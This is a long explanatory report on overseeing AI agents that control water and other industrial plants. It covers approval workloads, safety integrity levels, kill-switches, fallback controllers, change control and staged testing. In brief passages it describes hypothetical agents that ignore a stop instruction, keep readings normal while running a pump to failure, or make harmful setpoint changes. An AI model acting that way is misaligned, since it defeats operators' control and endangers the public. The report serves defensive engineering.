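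### 72 seconds for each decision

An agent that schedules pumps, valves and filters could propose 400 changes in an eight-hour shift. An operator who did nothing else would have 72 seconds to review each one, or 36 seconds if alarms and phone calls took up half the shift. If a proper check takes three minutes, the operator could review at most 160 proposals, even with the whole shift free.

Suppose four of the 400 proposals are harmful. If the operator caught errors as often as Yan's participants did, between one and two would get through in a typical shift. At the rate in Anthropic's test, three or four would. Neither rate predicts how a plant's staff would perform, but even at the better one, the utility would depend on other protections.

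Whether 72 seconds is fast enough depends on the process. The grid and pump figures below are rough engineering values, and the pump example assumes a pressure wave travels about one kilometre per second.

| Event | Time available | Compared with a 72-second review |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a high-voltage line | About 0.1 seconds for automatic equipment to disconnect the line | The review takes 720 times as long |
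| Sudden pump stop on a 2-kilometre water main | About 4 seconds for the pressure wave to reach the far end and return | The review takes 18 times as long |
| Routine chlorine adjustment at the water utility | 5 minutes until the next adjustment | Time for four reviews |
| Cooling fault in the simulated formaldehyde plant | 18 minutes | Time for 15 reviews |

Short circuits and sudden pump stops happen too fast for a person to approve the response, so plants already leave them to automatic protection. In slower cases, an operator can approve actions if there are only a few decisions to make. But having enough time does not guarantee a good decision. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants had 18 minutes and support from an AI, but the flood of alarms limited how much that support helped.

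### The dispute over whether approval helps

CISA and ASD's ACSC argue that people should take part in decisions, especially about critical operations, because humans remain responsible for functional safety and may have information the model lacks.

Critics reply that approval is often a formality. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* argues that the human in the loop is not working as designed, and cites an earlier Anthropic finding that users approve 93% of permission requests. Anthropic has since put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because if 97% of proposals are sound, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. Testers' responses to the planted commands in Anthropic's test are much better evidence, because every tester should have refused those commands.

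Automatic protection already acts faster than people, which is a good reason to automate emergency shutdowns. A protective relay, the device that detects a short circuit, does one simple thing that engineers have tested many times. An AI that chooses a chlorine dose has no comparable record, so the relay's speed doesn't justify letting an AI make discretionary changes alone.

Their argument about delay is stronger. If a storm arrives while the operator is dealing with a burst pipe, an urgent dose increase may wait for approval behind routine pump changes. The approval step then makes the water less safe. It can also leave the operator with the blame for a decision they had 36 seconds to consider. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that people can over-rely on AI even when they keep formal authority over the decision.

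The critics are probably right about frequent, routine approvals. The agencies are probably right about rare decisions with serious consequences, provided the operator has time and an independent source of information. Anthropic published results that count against manual review, but still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Asking only about exceptions

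One way to reduce the number of decisions is to let the agent act within limits and require a person's approval only for actions that exceed them. If 5% of the agent's 400 proposals needed approval, the operator would have 20 decisions to make in a shift and up to 24 minutes for each.

That average is misleading because exceptions tend to arrive together. A storm could change the river, the demand and the reservoir levels within the same hour. If all 20 requests came in that hour, the operator would have three minutes for each, with alarms sounding as well. The operator would also not have been involved in the other 380 changes and might not know what state the plant was in.

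Approval by exception also has the gateway's weakness. If a model under-doses the water but stays within its permitted range, it triggers no exception, so nobody reviews the error.

Some evidence suggests that people can supervise this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic measurements indicating that experienced users approve more agent actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. They seem to save their attention for when something looks wrong. But a programmer can usually see an agent's work on the screen, while a control-room operator sees the pipes only through sensors.

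### Asking according to consequences

The Australian Signals Directorate's method calls for human approval when an action could do serious harm or would be hard to reverse. At a plant, reversing a command does not always reverse its effect. An operator can change a chlorine setpoint back in a second, but cannot recall water already sent to the town.

The utility might apply the method as follows, with rules invented for illustration.

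| Proposed action | Can staff reverse the effect? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small change in pump speed | Yes, usually within minutes | The AI acts alone |
| Small change in chlorine, within a narrow range | Partly, because some water will already have left | The AI acts alone, and staff review the total change every hour |
| Large change in chlorine | Partly, and the dose could harm people | The operator approves after checking a second sensor |
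| Emptying a reservoir | Only after hours of refilling | The operator and an engineer both approve |
| Sending water around a filter | No, if the water reaches the town | The AI has no access to this command |

The hourly review exists because a series of small changes can add up to a large one. If the utility required approval only for changes above 0.1 milligrams per litre, a faulty model could make ten changes of 0.05 without approval.

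Yan's experiment gives a reason for caution, because fewer approval requests did not lead to more careful decisions. A group of 35 participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than participants who were asked to approve every action. When the assistant asked to take an action beyond its task, the group said yes two-thirds of the time.

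A plant can avoid part of this problem because engineers, rather than members of the public, would write the rules. Engineers can use "never" much more often, as with the filter in the table. They should be suspicious of any long list of actions marked "ask", because it postpones those decisions until a busy operator has to make them.

When an agent plans and acts alone, approving its plan may work better than approving each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they appear to read them. Before the hot weekend, the utility's operator could review a schedule of reservoir levels, pump use and chlorine ranges, and the agent would need new approval to depart from it. Someone would still have to judge whether the plan was safe, and checking a plan for 20 pumps over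 two days would take much longer than 72 seconds.

### Keeping staff able to judge

Approval depends on operators who could run the plant without the AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills and that staff may misread its outputs. They recommend training in how AI works, practice with alternative sensors, and written procedures for when outputs are invalid. Regular shifts without the AI would also help, but a utility that bought the AI to make up for a staff shortage may find them hard to arrange.

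The agencies also suggest that operators ask for AI outputs with explanations. Explanations may not help people catch errors, though. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. A fluent explanation of why the water needs more chlorine could persuade an operator to approve a bad dose.

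A short course is not enough either, according to research described in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The researchers recommend evaluating people and algorithms together, and testing how people respond when the technology performs well, moderately well and badly. The utility could do this in a simulator by mixing known bad recommendations with good ones. It should count both the bad doses that operators approve and the good ones they reject, because an operator who rejects everything would catch every error but make the AI useless.

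Managers can also look for signs of fatigue in the approval records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. It also recommends rotating staff between tasks and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits from approving the AI's output. At the utility, an operator whose bonus depends on lower pumping costs should not approve the agent's plan to save electricity.

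## Safety limits, overrides and manual operation

The command gateway and the control-room operator both screen the AI's requests, and either can let a bad one through. A safety instrumented system instead measures the process with its own sensors and acts when a measurement crosses a limit, whatever the cause. Engineers designed these systems to guard against faulty controllers and staff mistakes, and they work the same way when the faulty controller is an AI.

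### Why the safety system stands apart

HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator, divides this kind of protection into trips, which act once a measurement has crossed a limit, and interlocks, which prevent a person or controller from taking a dangerous action. A trip should normally stay in force until someone resets it.

The water utility already has a switch that cuts power to the dosing pump when there is too much chlorine. The switch doesn't protect against too little chlorine, so suppose the utility adds a shut-off on the outlet pipe, with its own chlorine sensor, relay and valve. If chlorine falls below 0.3 milligrams per litre, the valve closes and the town uses water from its reservoirs until staff correct the dose.

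The shut-off needs its own sensor because a single fault in one shared with the dosing model could both create a danger and disable the protection against it. For example, slime might make the shared sensor read high. The model would then lower the chlorine dose, and the shut-off, relying on the same reading, would leave the valve open.

*Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from a cross-industry safety group called The 61508 Association, lists five reasons to separate safety systems from control systems. The first is to avoid shared failures. The others are freedom to change the control system, easier checking of the safety system, better security, and less analysis overall. Freedom to change the control system matters more with AI because suppliers often replace their models.

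The separation between control and safety systems is also becoming harder to verify. Older plants often bought the two from different companies and kept them physically apart. By 2017 the Association found that integrated designs were increasingly common, in which separate controllers share a network and sometimes an engineering workstation. An AI programming assistant on a shared workstation might be able to edit the safety logic as well as the pump schedule. The Association mentions dedicated workstations as an option, and a plant that uses AI to write control code has good reason to buy one.

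### Safety integrity levels

The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with level 4 the most reliable. It grades functions that act no more than once a year by their **probability of failure on demand**, the chance that they fail when needed. For functions that act more often, it uses dangerous failures per hour, which the table converts into years. The bands come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) and the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs.

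| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | If needed more than once a year: one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | About 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | About 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | About 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | About 11,000 to 110,000 years |

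The probability depends heavily on testing. Suppose the utility's shut-off valve jams open once a century on average, with no outward sign, and staff test it every year. A jam then goes unnoticed for about six months, so the valve is out of action for half a year in every hundred. That gives a probability of failure on demand of 0.005, which falls within SIL 2. If staff tested the valve every four years, the probability would be 0.02 and the valve would drop to SIL 1. (IEC 61508 also has requirements for design and software, so a good number does not earn a level by itself.)

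Tests of safety systems miss some faults. The 61508 Association first calculates that a shut-off system with three pressure sensors and two valves reduces risk by a factor of 777. After it allows for imperfect tests and for faults that disable several sensors at once, the factor falls to 295, and the valves account for about four-fifths of the remaining probability of failure. Both results count as SIL 2, but the hazard would occur 2.6 times as often under the second calculation. A CIO who sees "SIL 2" on a data sheet should therefore ask what testing the rating assumes.

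Limits inside ordinary control software count for much less in a safety calculation. Control Global explains that a basic control system may not carry out a safety function rated SIL 1 or higher. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* says functions below SIL 1 reduce risk by a factor of ten or less. The utility's command gateway would normally fall below SIL 1. It might stop 99 bad commands out of 100, but the utility should not use that rate in its calculation unless engineers have built and tested the gateway to the standard.

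### How an AI can raise risk with the safety system unchanged

Engineers estimate how often an accident will get past a safety system with a simple formula:

**Hazard frequency = demand rate × probability of failure on demand**

A demand is any event that requires the safety system to act. When the utility's staff set the dose by hand, they aimed for 0.9 milligrams per litre, and chlorine fell to the 0.3 limit about once in ten years, a demand rate of 0.1 a year. Multiplying that rate by 0.005 gives 0.0005 hazards a year, or one in 2,000 years on average.

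The AI then saves money by holding chlorine near 0.6. This leaves less room for error, so chlorine now falls to the limit once a year. One demand a year multiplied by 0.005 gives one hazard in 200 years. The valve, its certificate and its test schedule have not changed, but under-treated water is ten times as likely to reach the town.

An AI can also make savings safely. If the model predicts storms and so halves the swings in chlorine levels, the utility can halve its margin above the limit without causing more demands on the safety system. But the smaller margin will be too small if a flood unlike anything in the training data brings the old swings back.

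HSE expects designers to consider control system failures that could raise the demand rate. It also does not accept a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) for a control system that engineers have not treated as safety equipment. If a supplier argues that a plant is safe because its AI fails less often than that, the AI becomes safety-related and has to meet the standard.

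The utility can check its own demand rate by counting how often the shut-off acts. A single closure in the first year of AI control would be weak evidence that the rate had risen, since at the old rate one year in ten would have a closure. It would still be a good reason to raise the setpoint while staff investigate.

### Where the formula stops working

If the AI caused a demand every day, the formula would predict almost two hazards a year. That cannot be right, because the valve jams only once a century.

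The formula assumes that a jammed valve usually goes unnoticed until staff find and repair it at the annual test. With daily demands, the next demand turns the jam into a hazard long before the test. The hazard frequency then cannot exceed the valve's own failure rate, and annual testing hardly helps.

| Demands on the shut-off | Hazard frequency from the formula | Hazard frequency allowing for when the valve jams |
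|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | One in 2,000 years | One in about 2,070 years |
| One a year | One in 200 years | One in about 270 years |
| One a month | One in 17 years | One in about 110 years |
| One a day | Almost two a year | One in about 100 years |

The last column assumes that demands arrive at random, that each test finds every jam, and that staff repair the valve after its first failure. The formula is accurate for rare demands, somewhat pessimistic at one a year and useless at one a day. HSE sets the limit at one demand a year and measures systems with more frequent demands by failures per hour instead.

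A valve that jams once a century has about 1.1 failures per million hours, which is only SIL 1 on the scale for frequent demands, though the valve was SIL 2 when the plant rarely needed it. An AI that raises demands from one a decade to one a month therefore leaves the plant with a lower level of protection than its engineers chose. Closing the valve so often may also wear it out faster.

The formula assumes that the demand and the failure are independent, so its result can also be too optimistic when slime on one sensor causes both.

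### AI inside a safety function

So far the AI has been outside the safety system. CISA and ASD's ACSC say language models should almost certainly be kept out of safety decisions, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. They also warn that AI systems may not meet the sector's safety standards. Their wording is less restrictive about a small predictive model with one fixed task.

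ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, covers that kind of case in more detail. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check the first class using existing functional safety standards. The second class needs additional methods to fill gaps in those standards, and no adequate set of methods is known for the third. A large language model that decides when to close the outlet valve would probably fall into the third class.

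The report's categories of AI also include AI that makes decisions within a safety function and AI outside the function that affects it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. The utility's dosing model is of the second kind, so even a purely economic optimiser can need a safety review.

TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A buyer could write the specification's requirements into a contract.

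Some safety functions could reasonably use AI. A camera with a trained model can recognise a person who has walked into a robot's path, which a pressure switch cannot do. However, it is hard to prove how often the model fails. Engineers can calculate a valve's reliability from the failure records of thousands of similar valves, but a model's failures depend on the conditions it meets, and nobody has a record of all the conditions it handles badly.

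Testing can supply some of the evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one demand in 100, a tester needs about 300 realistic demands in a row without a failure. Showing fewer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. A plant with one demand a year would have to simulate nearly all of these test demands, and a new version of the model would need a new set of tests. The outlet shut-off can work with a sensor and a relay, so the utility has no reason to use a model that needs this much testing.

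### A simple controller in reserve

A trip stops the process, which is expensive and sometimes dangerous. In an alternative design, a complicated controller runs the plant most of the time and a simple one takes over before the plant reaches a limit. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out this approach, known as the Simplex architecture, in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). The simple controller may waste chlorine and electricity, since it only has to keep the plant safe and be simple enough for engineers to verify.

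Sha's industrial example is the Boeing 777. Its flight computers have an advanced primary controller and a secondary one based on control laws that had already been used for years on the Boeing 747.

Choosing when to switch is the hard part. Suppose the utility's reservoir must not fall below 2.0 metres. At peak demand the level falls by 3 centimetres a minute, and the simple controller needs ten minutes to bring the standby pumps up to speed. The level will drop another 30 centimetres in that time, so the simple controller has to take over at 2.3 metres or higher. If it took over at 2.1 metres, the level would fall to 1.8 metres even if the controller worked perfectly.

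The best-documented use of this idea with a modern AI system is probably in Google's data centres. In 2018 Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind described an AI that controlled the cooling equipment directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, which the data centre's own control system checked against limits that staff had set. If the AI had to stop, the plant returned smoothly to ordinary rule-based control, and staff could leave AI mode at any time. The companies reported energy savings averaging around 30%, but they don't seem to have published how often the fallback took over. Their account is therefore good evidence that the design is practical, but weaker evidence that it works in an emergency.

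Unlike the gateway, this design does not require engineers to list every safe combination of commands for an agent that plans and acts alone, because the simple controller monitors the state of the plant. It might track reservoir levels, pipe pressure and chlorine, and take over if any of them neared a limit, whatever the agent had done to cause it. But it can respond only to what it measures. If the agent washed the filters in a bad order and let parasites through, the chlorine and pressure readings might both look normal.

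Someone must also decide when to give control back to the AI. If this happens automatically as soon as the reservoir reaches 2.31 metres, the two controllers may keep swapping control. HSE's rule for trips is sensible here too: a person resets the system after finding out why it switched.

### What a kill-switch stops

Gartner's *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) recommends a secure "kill-switch" or other override for all critical infrastructure, accessible only to authorised operators. The override is meant to keep people in ultimate control even when the AI is fully autonomous. Gartner does not specify what the switch should stop, and a water utility has at least four choices.

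| What the switch does | Effect | When it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the AI's commands and holds the last setpoints | The PLC keeps using the AI's final values | Those values were wrong, or the river is changing |
| Returns dosing to the PLC's own program | The dose follows water flow and the chlorine sensor | The sensor is faulty or the program is out of date |
| Stops the dosing pump | No more chlorine enters the water | Untreated water keeps flowing to the town |
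| Closes the outlet valve | No more water leaves the plant | The reservoirs run dry, leaving no water for hospitals or fire crews |

The second choice is usually the best default. A single button that "turns off the AI" could easily do the first, which leaves a bad dose in place.

An override that depends on a person is much less reliable than an automatic one. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the right action about one time in ten. It accepts one in 100 at best, and only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. A manual kill-switch alone would therefore normally cut the risk by a factor of ten, compared with 200 for the outlet shut-off.

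Restricting access to the switch reduces the risk of accidents and sabotage but creates a second difficulty, because a switch that only the CIO's deputy can use is useless when the deputy is away, such as overnight. The control-room operator on duty should be able to use it without asking anyone. A physical switch inside the locked control room would meet Gartner's condition and still work if the login system failed.

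Gartner's own example shows that a manual switch can be too slow to prevent harm. In it, a badly configured model misclassifies ordinary electricity demand as instability and disconnects customers across a region. This could happen within seconds, so an operator who used the switch a minute later would prevent further disconnections but would not restore any power. At the water plant, an operator might take ten minutes to notice a bad dose, confirm it and act. If the plant supplies 100 litres a second, 60,000 litres will have left by then.

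The kill switch is more useful for slow problems that no automatic limit covers, such as an agent that keeps every reading normal while running one pump until it fails.

Stopping equipment does not always make it safe. HSE separates protective actions that only isolate equipment or remove power from those that need something to keep running, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical to slow a reaction. A conveyor belt is safe once it stops, but a chemical reactor may be dangerous without cooling, and shutting down an electricity grid endangers the people who depend on it. Protections that must keep running also depend on power and water supplies that the same emergency may have cut off.

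The switch should also work without the AI's cooperation. An agent interprets an instruction to stop as it does any other input, so it may not comply. Blocking its commands at the gateway or cutting power to that connection works regardless of what the agent does.

### Going back to conventional automation

CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to update their existing safety and incident plans with procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI. They also ask operators to set thresholds for returning a process to traditional automation or manual operation, for example when the AI's performance drops too low, but they suggest no values. The utility might switch to the PLC's own program if the model has sent nothing for ten minutes, if the gateway has rejected three commands in an hour, or if two chlorine sensors differ by more than 0.2 milligrams per litre.

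If the AI was running a pump at 85% speed and the PLC's program would have chosen 60%, an abrupt switch from the AI to the PLC could send a pressure wave down the pipe. Control engineers prevent this with a "bumpless transfer", in which the standby program tracks the pump's current speed, starts from that speed when it takes over, and then moves gradually to the speed it would have chosen.

A fallback also becomes less reliable if nobody uses it. Over five years of AI control, engineers may replace two pumps and move a sensor without updating the old program. The shut-off valve arithmetic applies here too. If a change breaks the fallback unnoticed once every five years on average and staff test it annually, there is about a 10% chance that it will not work when the utility needs it. Monthly tests bring that below 1%. Running the plant without the AI for one day a month would test the fallback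 and give the operators practice.

### The 48-hour finding

Manual operation is a much harder fallback, and few organisations are sure they could sustain it. The SANS Institute, a cyber security training company, published its 2026 survey of industrial security on 10 November. It asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central SCADA or DCS control. Only 15% said they were fully capable, while 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know, according to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026).

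On 17 November the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and argued that resilience should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. The Coalition cites the 15% figure, as The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security*. The Coalition is mainly concerned about attackers who use AI, but a utility that had to disconnect a faulty AI and the control system around it would face the same 48 hours.

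The survey has weaknesses. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, points out that seven vendors sponsored it and that several of them sell monitoring tools for industrial networks. The answers are also opinions, since nobody timed a plant running by hand. The 40% who did not know may be the most informative group because they work in industrial security, though some of their plants might run well by hand.

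Executives were far more confident. In a separate SANS survey, every security leader who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's IT. Of these, 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time, and 38% expected isolated control systems to keep running indefinitely. Hinton warns that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS does not give the number of leaders. Losing office IT is also less severe than losing SCADA. Even so, only 58% of the leaders' incident exercises require plant managers and frontline operators to attend, so many of the answers are based on drills that don't require the people who would operate the plant manually.

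Other SANS figures suggest that having a plan is more common than testing it. In 2023 the SANS Institute found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) found that only a third tested or simulated the recovery of their control systems. In the 2026 survey, 16% had never formally tested their resilience plans, and 68% said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

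A rough staffing estimate shows why 48 hours is demanding. Suppose the utility has 12 pumping stations and reservoirs and, without SCADA, someone must visit each one every four hours. At half an hour per visit, including the drive, that is 36 hours of work a day, which would need five people on eight-hour shifts just for the visits. The treatment plant and the laboratory that tests the chlorine need their own staff too. A utility might find those people for a weekend by cancelling leave, but it could not do so for a month. In the SANS survey, ransomware kept a facility or system down for eight to 30 days in 31% of reported cases.

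Losing only the AI is much less serious. The PLCs and SCADA would still work, and the utility would go back to conventional automation without staff having to drive between reservoirs. The 15% figure therefore overstates the danger for a plant that has kept its old control programs in working order. It is more accurate for a plant that let the AI replace those programs, or whose staff can no longer trust any part of the control system after an agent has changed it.

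### Safe plants and a failing region

Each of these protections watches a single plant. A regional failure can develop while every plant stays within its limits.

Safety limits helped cause a blackout in South Australia in 2016, with no AI involved. On 28 September, storms brought down transmission lines and caused a series of voltage dips. The Australian Energy Market Operator investigated and found that settings at nine wind farms limited how many dips their turbines would ride through in a short period. When the count passed that limit, the turbines cut their output, as they were set to do, and the grid lost 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds. The power line from the neighbouring state overloaded, and its own protection disconnected it. About 850,000 customers lost power.

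AI could make such coincidences more common, because many operators may buy the same model. For example, 200 water utilities might use pumping agents from one supplier, each allowed to start up to 2 megawatts of pumps whenever electricity is cheap. That amount is harmless to any local network. But if the price drops and all 200 agents start all 2 megawatts within a minute, demand jumps by 400 megawatts. If the grid has only 300 megawatts of fast reserve, automatic equipment may have to disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied.

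The safety systems at the 200 plants measure chlorine, pressure and water level, so none of them would react. A control-room operator who reviewed the command would correctly approve it, because the best time to fill a reservoir is at night, when electricity is cheap. A kill switch would also be of little use, because nobody at any single plant would see a reason to press it.

A random delay would solve this problem. If each agent waited a random time of up to half an hour before starting its pumps, demand would rise by about 13 megawatts a minute and the grid could keep up. But the utilities cannot know that they need the delay, and the grid company may not know that they all run the same software. CISA and ASD's ACSC list cascading failure among the risks of more tightly coupled actions, but they address their advice to individual owners and operators. A limit on what 200 plants do together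 has to come from someone who can see all of them, such as the grid company, a regulator or the supplier.

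## Testing and controlling changes

A single wrong setting could also cause a regional failure. Gartner's February 2026 forecast of an AI-caused shutdown in a G20 country by 2028 concerns this kind of error. Its analyst Wam Voster attributes the risk to everyday errors such as "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal", rather than to hackers or natural disasters. He adds that even a model's developers can't always predict what a small configuration change will do.

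### The forecast and its critics

In Gartner's power grid example, a model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability. A misplaced decimal point could cause this. Suppose the model rates instability from 0 to 1 and disconnects customers above 0.80, but an engineer types 0.08. When people come home that evening and switch on their ovens, the rating rises to 0.10 and the model starts disconnecting towns. The example assumes that the grid company lets the model disconnect customers by itself. Grid companies normally use simple relays that measure frequency for that job.

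The press release gives no method, no probability and no definition of a shutdown, and refers Gartner's clients to a separate report. CybersecAsia, a trade publication, objects that vendors' marketing can easily amplify a prediction made this way, and argues that the greater risk lies in how organisations deploy, monitor and govern AI. It quotes Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, which sells software for managing the automated accounts that AI systems use to reach other software. He warns that if nobody manages these accounts properly, one misconfiguration can spread through all of them.

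CybersecAsia also cites Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company that stopped pumping in 2021 after ransomware hit its office IT. The case shows that attackers can halt infrastructure without breaching its control systems. But it is weak evidence against Gartner because AI controlled very few plants in 2021.

Some former security officials worry more about attackers, although they were not replying to Gartner. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, expects attackers to manipulate the data that autonomous systems rely on, so that the AI works as designed but still does harm. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), former National Security Agency head Paul Nakasone raises the possibility that a state that has broken into food or water systems could accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of its own AI agent.

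The governance critics and Gartner disagree less than they appear to. If one engineer can send a wrong threshold to a whole grid without review, the AI is misconfigured and the governance is bad, and the remedy is the same. The argument about attackers matters more in practice, because change controls don't stop someone who falsifies a chlorine reading.

### An update that crashed 8.5 million computers

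The best-known example of a small faulty change with huge effects is a software update that did not involve AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent the update to Windows computers that ran its software, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals and emergency call centres lost their systems.

CrowdStrike's own analysis traced the crash to a July configuration file containing rules for spotting attacks. Rules of this type had 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value, and the rules passed their tests and worked for months. The July file contained a rule that needed the value. The program read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

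CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, and cautious customers could stay a version or two behind, but configuration files went to everyone at once. The company withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. It has since begun releasing these files in stages too.

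### Who may change what

Many settings in an AI system look as harmless as that file, including alarm thresholds, the scaling of sensor readings, the written instructions given to a language model, and the list of tools an agent may use. Bob Wilson of Info-Tech Research Group told Network World that preventing accidents begins with tight control over who can change such settings, how they test and release the changes, and how quickly they can reverse them.

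The official guidance is consistent with this but gives little detail. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD)'s ACSC want operators to define a "known good state" so that they know when to restore a system from a backup. In separate guidance, ASD and its partners recommend keeping versions of an agent so that staff can go back to one that behaved well. Neither document sets out a procedure for making an individual change.

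For example, the process engineer at the water utility might want to raise the command gateway's upper limit for chlorine from 1.2 to 1.4 milligrams per litre for the summer. She writes down the old value, the new value, the reason and how to undo the change, and a second engineer checks the request. The gateway rejects any limit above 2.0, so nobody can enter 14 by mistake. The engineers use a test copy to simulate a faulty model that keeps sending higher chlorine setpoints, and confirm that the setpoint stops at 1.4. They then install the change on a weekday morning, when plenty of staff are around, and tell the control room.

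Changes to other equipment can affect the AI. Suppose a technician replaces a chlorine sensor that measures from 0 to 2 milligrams per litre with one that measures from 0 to 5, and updates the PLC but forgets to update the AI server. A true level of 0.9 now reaches the model as 0.36, and the model increases chlorine until the gateway stops it at 1.2. The utility's change procedure therefore has to cover the model and all its inputs.

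**Staged release** limits how many places a bad change can reach. A supplier serving 200 utilities could send a new dosing model to two, then to 20, then to the rest. It should wait long enough between stages for a fault to appear. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed machines immediately, but water may take two days to reach the last houses on a network, so a two-hour pause would reveal little about a dosing fault. A utility with only one plant can still start with one pumping station or a narrow range of doses.

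**Rollback** means returning to the previous version, and it depends on preparations that are easy to neglect. The utility needs a stored copy of the old model that still works with the current sensors. If the supplier hosts the model in its cloud and has retired the old version, the utility may have nothing to go back to. If the model keeps learning from its own adjustments, staff must also decide which day's version to restore. CrowdStrike's customers found that the way to undo a change must still work when the change has broken the system. At the utility, the PLC's own dosing program provides such a fallback.

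Moving to a new version should require approval from two engineers, but the control-room operator should be able to go back to the old version without anyone else's approval, as with the kill switch. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend reducing an agent's autonomy and access in response to failures. For example, the utility could keep the new model but return it to only giving advice.

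### From a simulation to the live plant

CISA and ASD's ACSC describe testing in stages. Operators begin with simple tests that they can repeat quickly, on equipment set up only for testing. They then move to more realistic systems, including hardware in the loop, and connect the AI to the live plant only after "sufficient testing" elsewhere. The agencies describe the first live use as further testing.

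**Hardware-in-the-loop testing** connects real control equipment to a simulated process. The utility would put a spare PLC on a bench and wire it to a computer that imitates the chlorine sensor and the pump. The AI sends a setpoint, the PLC responds as it would in the plant, and the computer calculates what would happen to the water. This can expose faults that a pure simulation can miss, such as a PLC that rounds 0.85 up to 0.9 or takes three seconds to accept a command.

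| Stage | At the water utility | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The model doses simulated water through thousands of storms and pump failures | Bad decisions in rare conditions | Faults in real equipment, and anything the simulation leaves out |
| Realistic test equipment | The same software versions and network settings as the plant, with no water | Incompatible software, slow connections | Physical effects |
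| Hardware in the loop | A spare PLC with simulated sensors and pumps | Timing faults, wrong units, rejected commands | Worn pumps, dirty sensors, staff habits |
| Limited production | One station, a narrow range of doses, extra staff | Behaviour with the real river and real people | Seasons and emergencies that don't occur during the trial |
| Full use | All stations and the full permitted range | Slow and rare faults | Faults that no sensor registers |

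Before limited production, the plant can add a step in which the model reads live data and records the doses it would have chosen, without sending commands. This carries almost no risk, and staff can compare the model's doses with their own. But the plant follows the staff's doses, so the trial doesn't show how the water would have responded to the model's. The trial could therefore miss a model's tendency to overcorrect its own mistakes, which would appear only once the model took control.

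The agencies do not say how much testing is enough. They recognise that not everyone has a test plant, and suggest asking the supplier what it tested and whether it used the same operating system and communication protocols. A small utility will probably rely on the supplier's answers. It could also look at the testbed for AI agents in OT released by the US Department of Energy, which *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) mentions in its review of research on power grids.

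### What happened when AI ran simulated plants

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested language models on a simulated chemical plant that turns an alcohol into acetone. The plant had 22 alarms and 11 safety functions. The researchers ran 20 fault scenarios, such as a failed pump or a leaking tank, and 18 of them stopped the plant when nobody intervened. The researchers then let an AI agent change setpoints, cut production or start standby pumps, but it could not bypass the safety functions.

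With three of the four models, the number of stops fell to seven, even though the software checked only that each command was valid. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, 13 scenarios still ended in a stop. These results are encouraging, but the comparison favors the AI because the baseline includes no human operator. A person in a real control room would also have started the standby pump.

In a leak scenario, an agent lowered the target level of a tank that was losing liquid, which made the tank drain faster. The plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run instead of 46.

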